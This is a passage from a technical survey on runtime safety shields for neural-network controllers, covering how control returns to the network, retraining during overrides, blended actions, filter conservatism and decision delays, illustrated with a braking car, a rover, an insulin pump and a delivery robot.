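The network therefore regains control, and the car accelerates without the shield testing that action, which Algorithm 3 rejected in the same state. The car reaches 9.8 m/s at 9.56 meters from the wall but needs 9.604 meters to stop. The shield rejects the network's next proposal, but the car still hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s.

If Ė is instead the rate under the network's proposed action, the car in this example stays safe because the condition requires far more margin. This doesn't prove that other systems would stay safe, since their rate may climb steeply within a single period.

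The repair takes one more check:

```
if the backup program is in control and the return condition fails:   execute P(s)
otherwise, if π(s) passes the acceptance test:                        execute π(s)
otherwise:                                                            execute P(s)
```

Now every network action that reaches the machine has passed the acceptance test, so the induction works for any return condition. A bad condition can cause chattering or keep the network from regaining control for too long, but it can't make the system unsafe. Phan and colleagues instead get the same protection by requiring that the return condition hold only in states where every action would pass the acceptance test.

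The microgrid experiments would not easily have revealed the gap, because the shield overrode the trained network so rarely that it seldom had to hand control back.

### Simulating the network before it returns

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a rule for returning control to the neural controller, which the original Simplex design lacked, and also retrains the network while the backup controller is in charge.

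Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the network. One simulates the network controlling the machine for T steps and returns control only if the acceptance test would pass at every step. The other measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in which the test would reject the network's action, and returns control if that distance exceeds a threshold ε. (The printed formula takes the largest such distance, but the rule makes sense only with the smallest.) Both rules check the current state, so neither returns control when the test would reject the network's next action. The exact values of T and ε made little difference in their experiments.

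The simulation differs from an earlier rule, published by Desai and colleagues in 2019, that returns control only if the machine would stay safe for the next two steps under any controller. That rule doesn't require predicting what the network will do, but it delays returning control to a well-behaved network because of dangers that only a much worse one would cause.

This comparison of the return rules uses the chattering car from the start of this section. The car starts 14.3 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, the invariant assumes 4 m/s² of braking, and the network always outputs +3 m/s². The results after 23 control periods are as follows.

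| Return rule | Changes of controller | Network actions executed | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh | 7 | 4 | 0.605 | 1.7 |
| Backup program for good | 1 | 1 | 2.676 | 0 |
| Wait one second, then test | 3 | 3 | 0.965 | 0.9 |
| Wait until five proposals in a row would pass | 2 | 6 | 1.725 | 3.3 |

The five-step rule, used in a version of the simulation by Phan and colleagues, makes the car brake for 17 periods and then lets the network act for five. The network acts more often under this rule than when the shield decides afresh each period, because the shield waits until the car is slow, when accelerating uses up little spare distance. However, the car spends longer at low speed in between, so whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the task. Gatekeeper also commits to several periods at a time, through its stored run.

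### The rover and its way out

Phan and colleagues tested the distance rule on a simulated rover, a disk 20 centimeters across that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s, it could brake at 1.6 m/s², and 32 sensors measured the distance to nearby obstacles. The shield accepted an action if the nearest reading afterwards would be at least the stopping distance plus 21 centimeters, or 41 centimeters at top speed. It returned control only when the nearest reading was at least 81 centimeters, whatever the rover's speed, so the rover could then drive at full speed for several more periods before the acceptance test could fail.

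With such a gap, the backup program has to do more than stop, because a rover parked 30 centimeters from an obstacle would never meet the return condition. Phan and colleagues' program brakes the rover to a halt, turns it in a random safe direction, and drives it that way until the network can take over or the rover has to brake again.

Of 10,000 runs from random starting positions, 456 involved an override. The backup program controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in those runs, an average of about 156 steps, or 16 seconds, per run. That is much longer than the half second the rover needs to stop.

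### Retraining the network during overrides

A shield that only replaces bad actions does not change the network, so the network may repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control, as happened in the 8-car platoon. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the backup program is in control. At every step, the network still computes an action, but the machine does not execute it. A simulation predicts the state that the action would have led to, and the training algorithm receives the current state, the action, the predicted state and a reward. For the rover, the reward was −20,000 for an action that would fail the acceptance test and 10,000 for reaching the target. Every other action received a penalty that grew with the distance to the target.

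The network's weights change only while the backup program is in control. Retraining doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Since the weights are frozen at other times, a simulation run before control returns to the network tests the same network that will take over.

Phan and colleagues measured the benefit by running the rover's network without a shield from the same 1,000 starting positions at four stages of retraining. A run ended as soon as the network output an action that the test would reject.

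| | Before | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a rejected action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Rejected actions fell steadily, but timeouts rose at first, and the average return was lower after 20,000 updates than before retraining. The final network was better than the original on all three measures. Phan and colleagues also continued the original training for three million more samples and found that this helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, which concentrated on situations where the network had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the rover may have learned this particular field better than it learned to avoid obstacles in general.

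The other case study was an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low. The device can't take a dose back, so the most the backup program can do is turn off the pump. A state counted as recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The shield returned control to the network if it rejected none of the network's actions in a simulation over a horizon of T = 10.

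In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the shield overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In 1,000 test runs without a shield, the original network made an unrecoverable decision every time, while the retrained network never did and had an average return 2.9 times as high. The improvement is large, but the team had deliberately made the original network bad by stopping its initial training early. The paper also lists only 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with the 250 runs in which an override triggered retraining.

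The choice of training data strongly affects how often a network makes unrecoverable decisions. In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million steps with two standard algorithms. In one version, the backup program replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own proposal, and the run ended safely. Networks trained on replacements made an unrecoverable decision in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps, while those trained with penalties made none. The first group probably failed because their training gave no evidence that their own proposals were bad.

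Damare and colleagues later added retraining to their microgrid shield and compared learning from the backup program's actions with learning from simulations of the network's own actions. They found that both helped about equally and preferred the backup program's actions, which need no simulation. In both versions, the network also received a penalty for the proposal that triggered the override, so this finding does not contradict the pendulum result.

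### Blending the two actions

Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to mix the two actions instead of choosing one. Ramakrishna and colleagues write the executed action as

a = w π(s) + (1 − w) P(s)

with a weight w between 0 and 1. A switching shield uses only w = 1 and w = 0. Their system lets the weight move in small steps between the two, and a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses it to balance speed against violations.

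Ramakrishna and colleagues tested this method on a small remote-controlled car on an indoor track. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used conventional lane detection. The car left the track 60 percent less often than with the network alone, and drove faster. Because it still left the track sometimes, they limit the method to soft constraints, which are rules that a system may break with some penalty. They do not prove that the car stays on the track.

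The proof for P does not extend to a blend, because it covers only P's own actions. Suppose the example car is moving at 10 m/s with half a meter of margin under the original invariant. Full braking is safe, but an equal blend of +3 and −5 m/s² gives −1 m/s², which reduces the margin by about 0.8 meters in one period and takes the car out of φ.

A blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. Consider a car moving at 10 m/s toward a railway crossing that lies between 10.5 and 14.5 meters ahead. The car can safely hold its speed and drive across, or brake at 5 m/s² and stop after 10 meters, just before the crossing. A blend of 20 percent of the first action and 80 percent of the second brakes at 4 m/s², which, if sustained, stops the car after 12.5 meters, on the rails. Similarly, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, a blend of the two can steer into the tree.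 Blending two safe actions is safe only if every action between them is also safe.

A shield can fix this by running the acceptance test on the blend, just as it does on the network's action, because the induction doesn't depend on where a proposal comes from. It might try w = 1, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and execute P(s) in full if all of them fail. Each extra weight requires another prediction.

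A tested blend is safe but may not be smooth. At 11.5 meters and 10 m/s, where the shield rejects +3 m/s², the largest acceleration that passes is about 2.41 m/s², a blend with 93 percent of the network's action. Applying it uses up all the spare distance, so only full braking passes in the next period, and the acceleration still drops by more than 7 m/s² at once. For a smoother ride, the shield must start braking earlier, while some margin remains. The backup control barrier function does this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink.

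## Why shields override safe actions

Braking early gives a smoother ride, but the shield then rejects some actions that would have done no harm. A shield's *conservatism* is the gap between the actions it accepts and those that are really safe. Control theorists define safety using the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the machine can, within its limits, stay out of the unsafe set forever. An action is safe if it leads to a state in the kernel without passing through an unsafe one. By this definition, accelerating toward a wall 30 meters away is safe even if the network would later hit it, because the shield can still step in after that action.

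The kernel contains every recoverable state, and the recoverable states include all of φ. Some states in the kernel may not be recoverable because the backup program fails where a better one would succeed, and φ may leave out states that the backup program could handle. The acceptance test can also reject safe actions if it uses a pessimistic prediction.

If 5 m/s² is the car's maximum braking, all three sets are the same. The invariant v² ≤ 10d then describes the kernel exactly, and a one-step test with an exact prediction never overrides a safe action. If the engineer assumes only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the invariant becomes the smaller set v² ≤ 5d, and at 10 m/s the car needs 20 meters in front of it instead of 10.

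### How to measure the gap

Kim and colleagues compare shields by their *filter-inactive sets*, the states in which a shield leaves the network's action unchanged. This set also depends on the network, since a network that always brakes would rarely trigger an override. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same network for every shield.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a robot follows a straight line past a round obstacle, and its backup program drives it to a parallel line on the far side of the obstacle's center. They computed the exact viability kernel and plotted each shield's inactive set against it. Model predictive shielding and the backup barrier function intervened in many states from which the robot could have safely continued and switched to the backup later. Gatekeeper, which searches for a later time to switch, had a visibly larger inactive set.

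The exact kernel came from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which computes the best result that any control could achieve from each state. If ℓ(s) is positive on unsafe states, the method finds

V(s) = the minimum over all controls of the maximum over time of ℓ(s_t)

V(s) is zero or negative where some control keeps the machine safe over the whole horizon. Computing V becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and Zhu and colleagues put the limit at about five in 2019. *ConDR* (2026) tests learned approximations of V. It has an exact answer for two aircraft problems, with three and six variables, but not for its problems with nine and 13. Where the exact answer exists, the tests start from states known to be safe and report both the collision rate and the fraction of overrides. Both numbers matter because a filter could score perfectly on one of them by always overriding or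 never overriding.

For larger systems, researchers often measure the share of overrides that prevented a violation. The share was 74 percent for the 18-variable oscillator of Zhu and colleagues, and *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) reports a share 10.2 percent higher than theirs for its own shields. This measure also depends on the network. If a network never proposes an unsafe action, every override is needless, and the share is zero even for a shield that rarely overrides.

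The total number of overrides is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how many were needless. When Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to their self-driving benchmark, the shield overrode the network 108,320 times, while the network failed 203 times without the shield. But steering around an obstacle can take many necessary overrides in a row.

Park and colleagues build the measure into the filter. Their filter samples N control sequences and overrides the network only if none of them is safe. They call a filter *ε-restrictive* if it overrides only when a safe future sequence is unlikely to exist. With ε = 0, it overrides only when none exists. Taking more samples reduces needless overrides. For example, if 1 percent of the sequences are safe, 500 independent samples have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing all of them.

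### An invariant with the wrong shape

A verifier searches for E among functions of a chosen form, and the true safe set may not have that form. In the car example, the boundary v² = 10d is a curve. Suppose that the verifier can use only straight lines and that the car can travel at up to 15 m/s. The function E(s) = 3v − d then satisfies all three barrier conditions. A coefficient much smaller than 3 would fail, because at high speed the wall approaches faster than braking reduces the required distance. The invariant is now d ≥ 3v, which requires 30 meters at 10 m/s, three times the braking distance, and 3 meters at 1 m/s, where 10 centimeters is enough.

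Higher-degree polynomials can follow a curved boundary more closely. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, with a two-hour limit for finding an invariant. The number of state variables and the degree determine the number of possible terms in the table.

| Benchmark | Degree | Possible terms in E | Overrides | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
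| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 70 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 495 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 153 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 4,845 | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | 735,471 | timed out | – |

Raising the degree from 4 to 8 removed 24 percent of the pendulum's overrides with little extra running time. For the self-driving car, it removed only 4 percent and nearly quadrupled the added running time, because the shield has to evaluate the longer polynomial at every step. Raising the degree this far is impractical for the platoon, because a polynomial of degree 8 in its 16 state variables has hundreds of thousands of possible terms, and the solver has to find a coefficient for each. The degree can also be too low for the search to find an adequate invariant, as happened at degree 2 for both the pendulum and the self-driving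 car.

The comparison is reliable only within the table because, as with the platoon, the totals at degree 4 differ from the paper's main results, which list 65 overrides for the pendulum and 236 for the self-driving car.

A small invariant doesn't cause unnecessary overrides if the network keeps the system away from the invariant's boundary. In the first version of the pendulum, the limit was 90 degrees, and the invariant covered much less of the state space than that limit allowed. The shield still never overrode the network in simulation, because a well-trained network kept the rod close to upright.

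### Proof conditions that ask for too much

The third barrier condition of Zhu and colleagues also applies to states outside φ. The shielded system never visits those states, but a good invariant can still be ruled out because the condition fails there.

Suppose the road is 30 meters long and the car's braking drops from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s² above 18 m/s. The invariant φ is still sound, because v² ≤ 10d limits the car to 17.3 m/s at 30 meters. But at 20 m/s, outside φ, braking at 4 m/s² makes v² − 10d rise, so the verifier rejects the certificate. If certificates must have the form v² − cd, the best one that passes is v² − 8d, and a car moving at 10 m/s then needs 12.5 meters instead of 10 meters. A condition that applied only inside φ would have kept the 10-meter distance.

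*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) relaxes the condition in a different way. In continuous time, it requires

dE/dt ≤ λE

Setting λ = 0 gives the older condition, under which E is never allowed to rise. A negative λ lets E rise inside φ but not at its boundary, as in the microgrid certificate. According to the paper, the condition becomes less conservative as λ decreases. A negative λ would not help with the fading brakes, however, because outside φ it requires E to fall.

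These conditions apply to the backup program. If they also applied to the network, it could not even coast, because only full braking keeps the car's E from rising. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the same problem in controllers derived from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which never let the safety value get worse. Designers usually avoid this problem by activating the filter only near the boundary. Algorithm 3 has the same effect because it limits the value of E after the step but not how much E changes.

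### Planning for the worst case

A bound on disturbances has to cover the worst conditions, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary in milder ones. If the road might be icy, 2.5 m/s² may be the right braking rate to assume, and the extra 10 meters of braking distance at 10 m/s are necessary, though they would not be on a dry road. Whether an override was needless therefore depends on the information available to the shield when it intervened.

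A better estimate of the disturbance can reduce this loss. Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to measurements at run time can give tight bounds on the disturbance. But the designer still has to choose where to cut the distribution off. A tighter cutoff lets the shield accept more actions, but the disturbance will exceed it on more days.

### A weak backup, or several

The car also needs 20 meters to stop from 10 m/s if its brakes can deliver 5 m/s² but the backup program uses only half of that. The distance is the same as on the icy road, but better measurements won't reduce it here. A backup program that used the brakes fully would cut it to 10 meters.

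*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) notes that simulating a backup controller can enlarge a small safe set, but that the gain depends on the choice of controller and terminal set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses pieces of backup trajectories to enlarge the terminal set while the system runs. This is sound in a deterministic system because any state on a successful recovery trajectory is itself recoverable.

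Another remedy is to give the shield more than one backup maneuver. Suppose the wall is a parked truck, and the car can either brake at 5 m/s² or swerve into an empty lane, which takes one second. At speed v, braking needs v²/10 meters and swerving needs v meters, so braking needs less room only below 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, a shield that can only brake needs 40 meters, while one that can also swerve needs 20.

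The two-branch program for the Duffing oscillator already combined two invariants in this way. *SafeSpace* (2026) does the same for filters that adjust the network's action. Combining the sets is harder for these filters because one action may have to satisfy several constraints at once, whereas a switching shield only has to pick one backup and follow it.

### Two backups on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) applies this idea to a robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. Both backup programs steer toward a point farther along the path, with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. Each has a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which it provably brings the robot back to the path without exceeding the 1-meter limit.

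The region depends on how sharply the path bends. A region that worked for every bend would be small, so the team divides the possible curvatures into narrow bins and computes a separate region for each. The computation has two stages:

1. For each backup, find an ellipse of small errors around the path within which deviations shrink at every curvature.
2. For each curvature bin, divide the remaining states into cells and compute every path the robot could take from each cell. Keep a cell if all these paths stay within the limit and reach the ellipse. Otherwise split it and try again.

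This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup configuration, and the team tried 24 configurations. At run time, the shield estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects the regions for the bins that might apply. Fewer bins give a larger intersection. The shield accepts the network's action if the predicted state lies in the resulting region for either backup. During a recovery, it may switch to a faster backup, and it returns control to the network once the robot is inside the ellipse, with no fixed dwell time.

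In the first test, the simulated robot followed exactly the equations used in the proofs. The team ran each setup 1,000 times and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run.

| Backup programs | Mean deviation at override (m) | Largest deviation at override (m) | Mean recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower one only | 0.406 | 0.601 | 2.819 |
| Faster one only | 0.392 | 0.656 | 2.337 |
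| Both | 0.439 | 0.706 | 2.463 |

The robot never strayed more than 1 meter from the path. On average, the shield let the robot drift 12 percent farther before overriding when it had both backups than when it had only the faster one. The comparison with the slower backup is less clear, because the main controller also drove more slowly in those runs. The gain is modest, and the experiment does not separate it from the effect of the curvature bins.

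Predicting one control period of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in the matched simulation, but on hardware the robot strayed by as much as 11.44 meters. The team then made the shield predict further ahead, which makes it override earlier. With a half-second prediction, each backup on its own kept the robot within the limit on all the circular test tracks, but the robot exceeded it three times when the two were used together. Only a 0.75-second prediction kept every setup safe, with a largest deviation of 0.68 meters.

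Jäger and colleagues trace the pair's violations to moments when the shield switched directly to the faster backup. The numbers are small, but errors in the model seem to have gone unnoticed earlier because the smaller regions kept the robot farther from the limit. The second backup let the robot go closer, which left less room to absorb those errors.

The curvature estimate has a similar weakness. Averaging over many points of the path filters out noise but can miss a sharp bend, so the shield uses a region that is too large. Averaging over only a few points causes needless overrides. The team used the short average in the ideal simulation and the long one on the real robot. On an urban track, the shield predicted 0.6 seconds ahead and protected a network trained on human driving. Over three runs, it overrode the network about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds at a time, and the robot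 stayed within 0.42 meters of the path.

### When two situations look the same

All of these shields have access to the machine's state. A robot that plans from camera images often has only a *latent*, a list of numbers into which a neural network called an encoder compresses the image. If the encoder discards an obstacle, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce the same latent. A filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must then make the same decision about that action in both situations, and a cautious filter will reject it in both.

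In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how conservative a latent forces the filter to be. They start with recorded actions, each labeled safe if the backup could still recover afterwards and a hazard otherwise. They group similar latents and actions into cells because no two recorded latents are exactly the same. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

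If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the data, the share of safe actions it rejects is at least the overlap. Suppose a cell holds 40 safe actions and one hazard. The filter can reject the hazard only by rejecting the 40 safe actions too, and it has to do this in every mixed cell.

In their simulated test, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, and braking was the backup. They compared three designs. The first used the planner's own latent, the second added the safety labels to the planner's training, and the third gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

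For the comparison, each filter used a trained classifier that scores how dangerous an action is. The team set its threshold by *conformal calibration*. They scored 598 recorded hazards and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard drawn in the same way would then have at most a 2 percent chance of scoring below the threshold and passing the filter. All three filters therefore had the same bound on missed hazards and differed only in how many safe actions they rejected.

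| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Planner reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's latent, trained with labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached the goal in 72 percent of the episodes where this was possible, but 48 percent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block, compared with 7 percent with the separate encoder.

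To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter on the separate encoder decided correctly in 86 percent of the pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had not kept that information.

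The overlap has limits as a measure. It depends on cell size, and for the separate encoder it ranged from 37 percent with small cells to 54 percent with large ones. The trained classifiers can reject a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap, because they can separate actions within a cell. Their rejections also depend on how well they learned. The same kind of classifier rejected 25.9 percent of safe actions when it received the full state, including the block's position, which is more than with the separate encoder. The overlap also leaves out any conservatism due to a weak backup, because the labels count an action as safe only if braking can still save the ball.

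The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the planner's two encoders each come from a single training run. The calibration used random actions, so the 2 percent bound does not strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

### When an early override is worth its cost

An early override is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a crash, multiplied by the harm the crash would do, exceeds the harm done by the override. If a needless override delays the car by two seconds and a crash takes it out of service for a week, the override is worthwhile even if it has only a one in 300,000 chance of preventing a crash. Models are rarely accurate enough to rule out a chance that small, and a wide margin also allows for delays. The delivery robot's shield, for example, was safe in theory but failed on hardware until it overrode much earlier.

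The first argument for minimal intervention is that an override can do more harm than a two-second delay. The robot in the hallway never reached its goal under two of the three shields, and the planner in the maze reached its goal about half as often with a poor filter as with a good one. An override can also add risk, as when the highway car changed lanes for no reason.

Needless overrides may affect training too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter in place can still produce the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint, contrary to what it describes as a common belief that enforcing safety during training limits how good a network can become. But a network can't learn to use an action that the shield always rejects, so a filter that blocks the only good route still limits performance.

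How many safe actions a cautious shield rejects also depends on the information it receives. In the maze, lowering the permitted share of missed hazards from 20 percent to 0.2 percent raised the share of rejected safe actions from 4.4 to 28.0 percent with the separate encoder, and from 4.1 to 66.8 percent with the planner's latent. A designer who wants very few missed hazards may therefore gain more from a better encoder than from a different threshold.

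A safety margin chosen to cover a measured error is widest where the error is largest. A badly shaped invariant or an overly strict proof condition also adds margin, but this extra margin isn't matched to the model's error and may be missing where the model is least accurate. Removing it makes sense, but only together with a test on the real machine, because it may have been covering errors that nobody had measured.

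## Decisions made too late

A correct decision can still fail if it arrives late. Suppose the car is 11.5 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, where the one-step test rejects another control period of acceleration at 3 m/s². If the rejection takes effect one period late and the car keeps accelerating in the meantime, its stopping distance will be about 12 centimeters longer than the distance left, so it will hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

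Three delays can make a decision late:

- *Sampling delay.* The shield reads the state once per control period, so a danger that arises just after one sample has no effect on its decisions until the next.
- *Computation delay.* The test takes time, and the machine keeps moving under the previous action until the result is ready.
- *Observation delay.* Sensors and data links take time to deliver a measurement, so the state that the shield reads is already out of date.

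These delays add up. Suppose a shield reads its sensors every 100 milliseconds, the camera data is 100 milliseconds old, and the test takes 50 milliseconds. If an obstacle appears at the worst moment, a quarter of a second passes before the brakes engage. A car at 10 m/s covers 2.5 meters in that time.

### Jumping past the boundary between samples

Sampling delay alone can make a rule based only on the current state fail. Filters based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability often use such a rule. With E now denoting the safety value that the reachability method computes, they leave the network in control while E(s) < 0 and switch to the safest available control when E(s) reaches zero.

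In continuous time this is sound, because E can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, and the filter acts at that instant. But a digital controller checks E only at each sample. In the car example, E is −15 at one sample and 1.24 at the next, so the car has crossed the boundary between checks and the backup program can no longer save it.

Engineers often switch a little before the boundary, at a margin they tune by hand. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computes the margin instead. (The paper uses the opposite sign for E.) Let

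E⁺(s) = the maximum of E over every state the machine could pass through in the next Δt seconds

The maximum covers all possible actions and disturbances, including the worst. The *one-step expanded boundary* is where E⁺(s) = 0, and the switching rule is

```
if E⁺(s) < 0, execute π(s)
otherwise, execute P(s)
```

Here P is the safest control according to the reachability computation. The solver that computed E can also compute E⁺. It starts from the finished E and runs for only one control period, with both the control and the disturbance pushing toward danger. In the computation of E, the control steered away from danger and only the disturbance pushed toward it.

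The proof considers what happens after the rule has left the network in control at a state s with E⁺(s) < 0. There are three possibilities for the next state s':

1. E⁺(s') < 0. The machine is outside both boundaries, and the network may continue.
2. E⁺(s') ≥ 0 but E(s') < 0. The machine has crossed the expanded boundary but not the original one. The filter switches to P, which can still keep the machine safe.
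3. E(s') ≥ 0. This is impossible, because E⁺(s) < 0 means that no action or disturbance could take the machine to such a state within one period.

(The printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round in the last case, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

Borquez compared the two boundaries in simulation with a Dubins car, a robot that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It moved at 0.3 m/s through a 2 by 5.6 meter enclosure with four round obstacles, while a random disturbance of up to 0.03 m/s pushed it off course. The main controller was a conventional planner set up to ignore the obstacles, so the filter had to do all the avoiding. The simulation ran 100 times for each boundary at each of four control periods. Each table cell lists the original boundary first and the expanded one second. The medians cover only the runs with a collision.

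| Control period (s) | Safe runs out of 100 | Median deepest penetration (mm) | Median time to first collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 → 67 | 15.7 → 7.5 | 5.7 → 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 → 82 | 27.8 → 5.7 | 5.6 → 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 6 → 85 | 35.7 → 16.3 | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 6 → 86 | 46.1 → 12.1 | 5.4 → 11.3 |

The expanded boundary prevented most collisions, but the robot still collided in 14 to 33 of every 100 runs. If the proof were valid, there would have been no collisions, since the filter had the exact state and an exact model. Borquez acknowledges that the method gives no guarantee in practice and attributes the collisions to E itself. The reachability computation assumes that the safest control can change at every instant, but the real controller holds each action for a whole period. Case 2 of the proof is too optimistic because avoiding a collision may require P to adjust the steering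 faster than the controller allows.

Numerical error may have contributed too. Borquez computed E on a grid with points 2 centimeters apart, and the median penetrations under the expanded boundary were all smaller than that.

The method did better with longer control periods, which seems backwards. Borquez suggests that the expansion grows with the period because it allows for the worst possible action, but the planner rarely takes that action, so the unused margin makes up for some of the error in E.

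### Testing the proposed action instead

Algorithm 3 also prevents the jump, but it tests the action the network proposed, so it doesn't need to assume the worst one.

For a car at 10 m/s that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the expanded boundary is 11.624 meters from the wall. The backup program takes over when the car is closer than that, even if the network is already braking at 4 m/s². The one-step test accepts that braking down to 10.2 meters.

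The expanded boundary has an advantage when time is short, because E⁺ depends only on the state. The filter can evaluate E⁺ while the network is still computing its proposal, and the result still holds even if the proposal changes. A test of the proposed action can't start until the network has finished.

A different remedy for the failures in the Dubins experiment is to check safety over a whole time step. The third barrier condition of Zhu and colleagues already does this with the action held constant, so their backup program doesn't need faster adjustment. Borquez likewise suggests computing the safe set directly in discrete time, and adds that the one-step expansion would work with other kinds of certificate.

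### How long the test takes

The second delay depends on how much the shield has to compute at run time. The delivery-robot shield of Jäger and colleagues looks up regions computed in advance. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, both well within the 50-millisecond control period. But the slowest decision took about 150 times as long as the average, so a shield's average decision time is weak evidence that it will always be on time.

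Other shields do much more at each step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a robot-arm filter that takes its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A large vision-language model turns the camera images, the rule and the arm's position into a list of numbers. A small network called a critic then scores how safe the proposed action is, and the filter replaces the action if the score is too low.

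The arm needs a new action every 50 milliseconds. The vision-language model took about 42 milliseconds, while the critic and the small network that proposes a safe action each took less than half a millisecond. Using that network's action directly brought the total to about 43 milliseconds, just within the limit.

In their main experiments, however, Tabbara and colleagues wanted the replacement to stay close to the original action. The version they timed generated 200 candidates, scored them all and chose the closest safe one. This took about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the limit. The simulator paused while the filter worked, so the delay could not affect the results. On a physical arm, more than four control periods would have passed before the decision arrived.

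The faster version was about as safe on most tasks, but it was sometimes less successful. When the arm had to stack three blocks using camera images, it succeeded 33 percent of the time with the faster version and 52 percent with the slower one. All these timings are averages over 100 steps on powerful hardware, so even the 43-millisecond figure doesn't show that the filter would meet every deadline.

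Guaranteeing a maximum computation time is harder than achieving a low average. Jäger and colleagues point out that some filters solve an optimization problem at each step, and that the longest solving time is hard to bound when the machine's dynamics make the problem non-convex. Filters that compute reachable sets face a similar difficulty, because simple shapes such as boxes are fast to compute but accumulate error over a long horizon, while more accurate shapes take too long on a small onboard computer.

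### Deciding for the moment when the decision takes effect

If the computation time is known, the shield can take it into account. Suppose that the test takes a full control period. While it runs, the car carries out an action that the shield approved earlier, and the new decision takes effect only afterwards. The shield therefore needs two predictions:

```
s1 = state reached from s by the action already under way
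s2 = state reached from s1 by the network's new proposal
if E(s2) ≤ 0, schedule the network's proposal
otherwise, schedule P(s1)
```

The induction works as before, but it starts from s1, which is in φ because of the previous decision. The backup program has to use the predicted state s1 rather than the measured state s, because its action will begin in s1.

At 10 m/s, if the car is already accelerating at 3 m/s² and the network proposes to keep accelerating, the distance the car needs in front of it rises from 11.624 to 13.296 meters. If the car is braking fully instead, 11.544 meters is enough, because it will have slowed down by the time it starts to accelerate.

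No shield can change what happens before its first decision takes effect. If the car starts 11.5 meters from the wall with a period of acceleration already under way, it will crash whatever the shield decides. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) makes this limit explicit for filters that adjust the network's action. Its proof covers the time from the first delayed action onward, and a separate assumption covers the time before it. The filter evaluates its safety condition at the predicted state and includes a term for prediction errors, which disappears if the prediction is exact.

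### Starting the computation early

A shield that computes at fixed intervals may do a lot of unnecessary work when the machine is far from danger. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, start a computation only when the machine will soon need a new action. Their filter is of the kind that limits how fast E may rise. Define the *residual* of an action as

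r(s, a) = dE/dt − α(−E)

where dE/dt is the rate under the worst disturbance. An action respects the limit if its residual is zero or negative.

A computation takes at most T seconds, and the new action takes effect exactly T seconds after the computation starts. The old action stays in force until then.

First, the old action must satisfy the limit until the new one takes over. If its residual r can rise by at most c₁ per second, the computation has to start while r ≤ −c₁T, so that r can't rise above zero before the T seconds are over.

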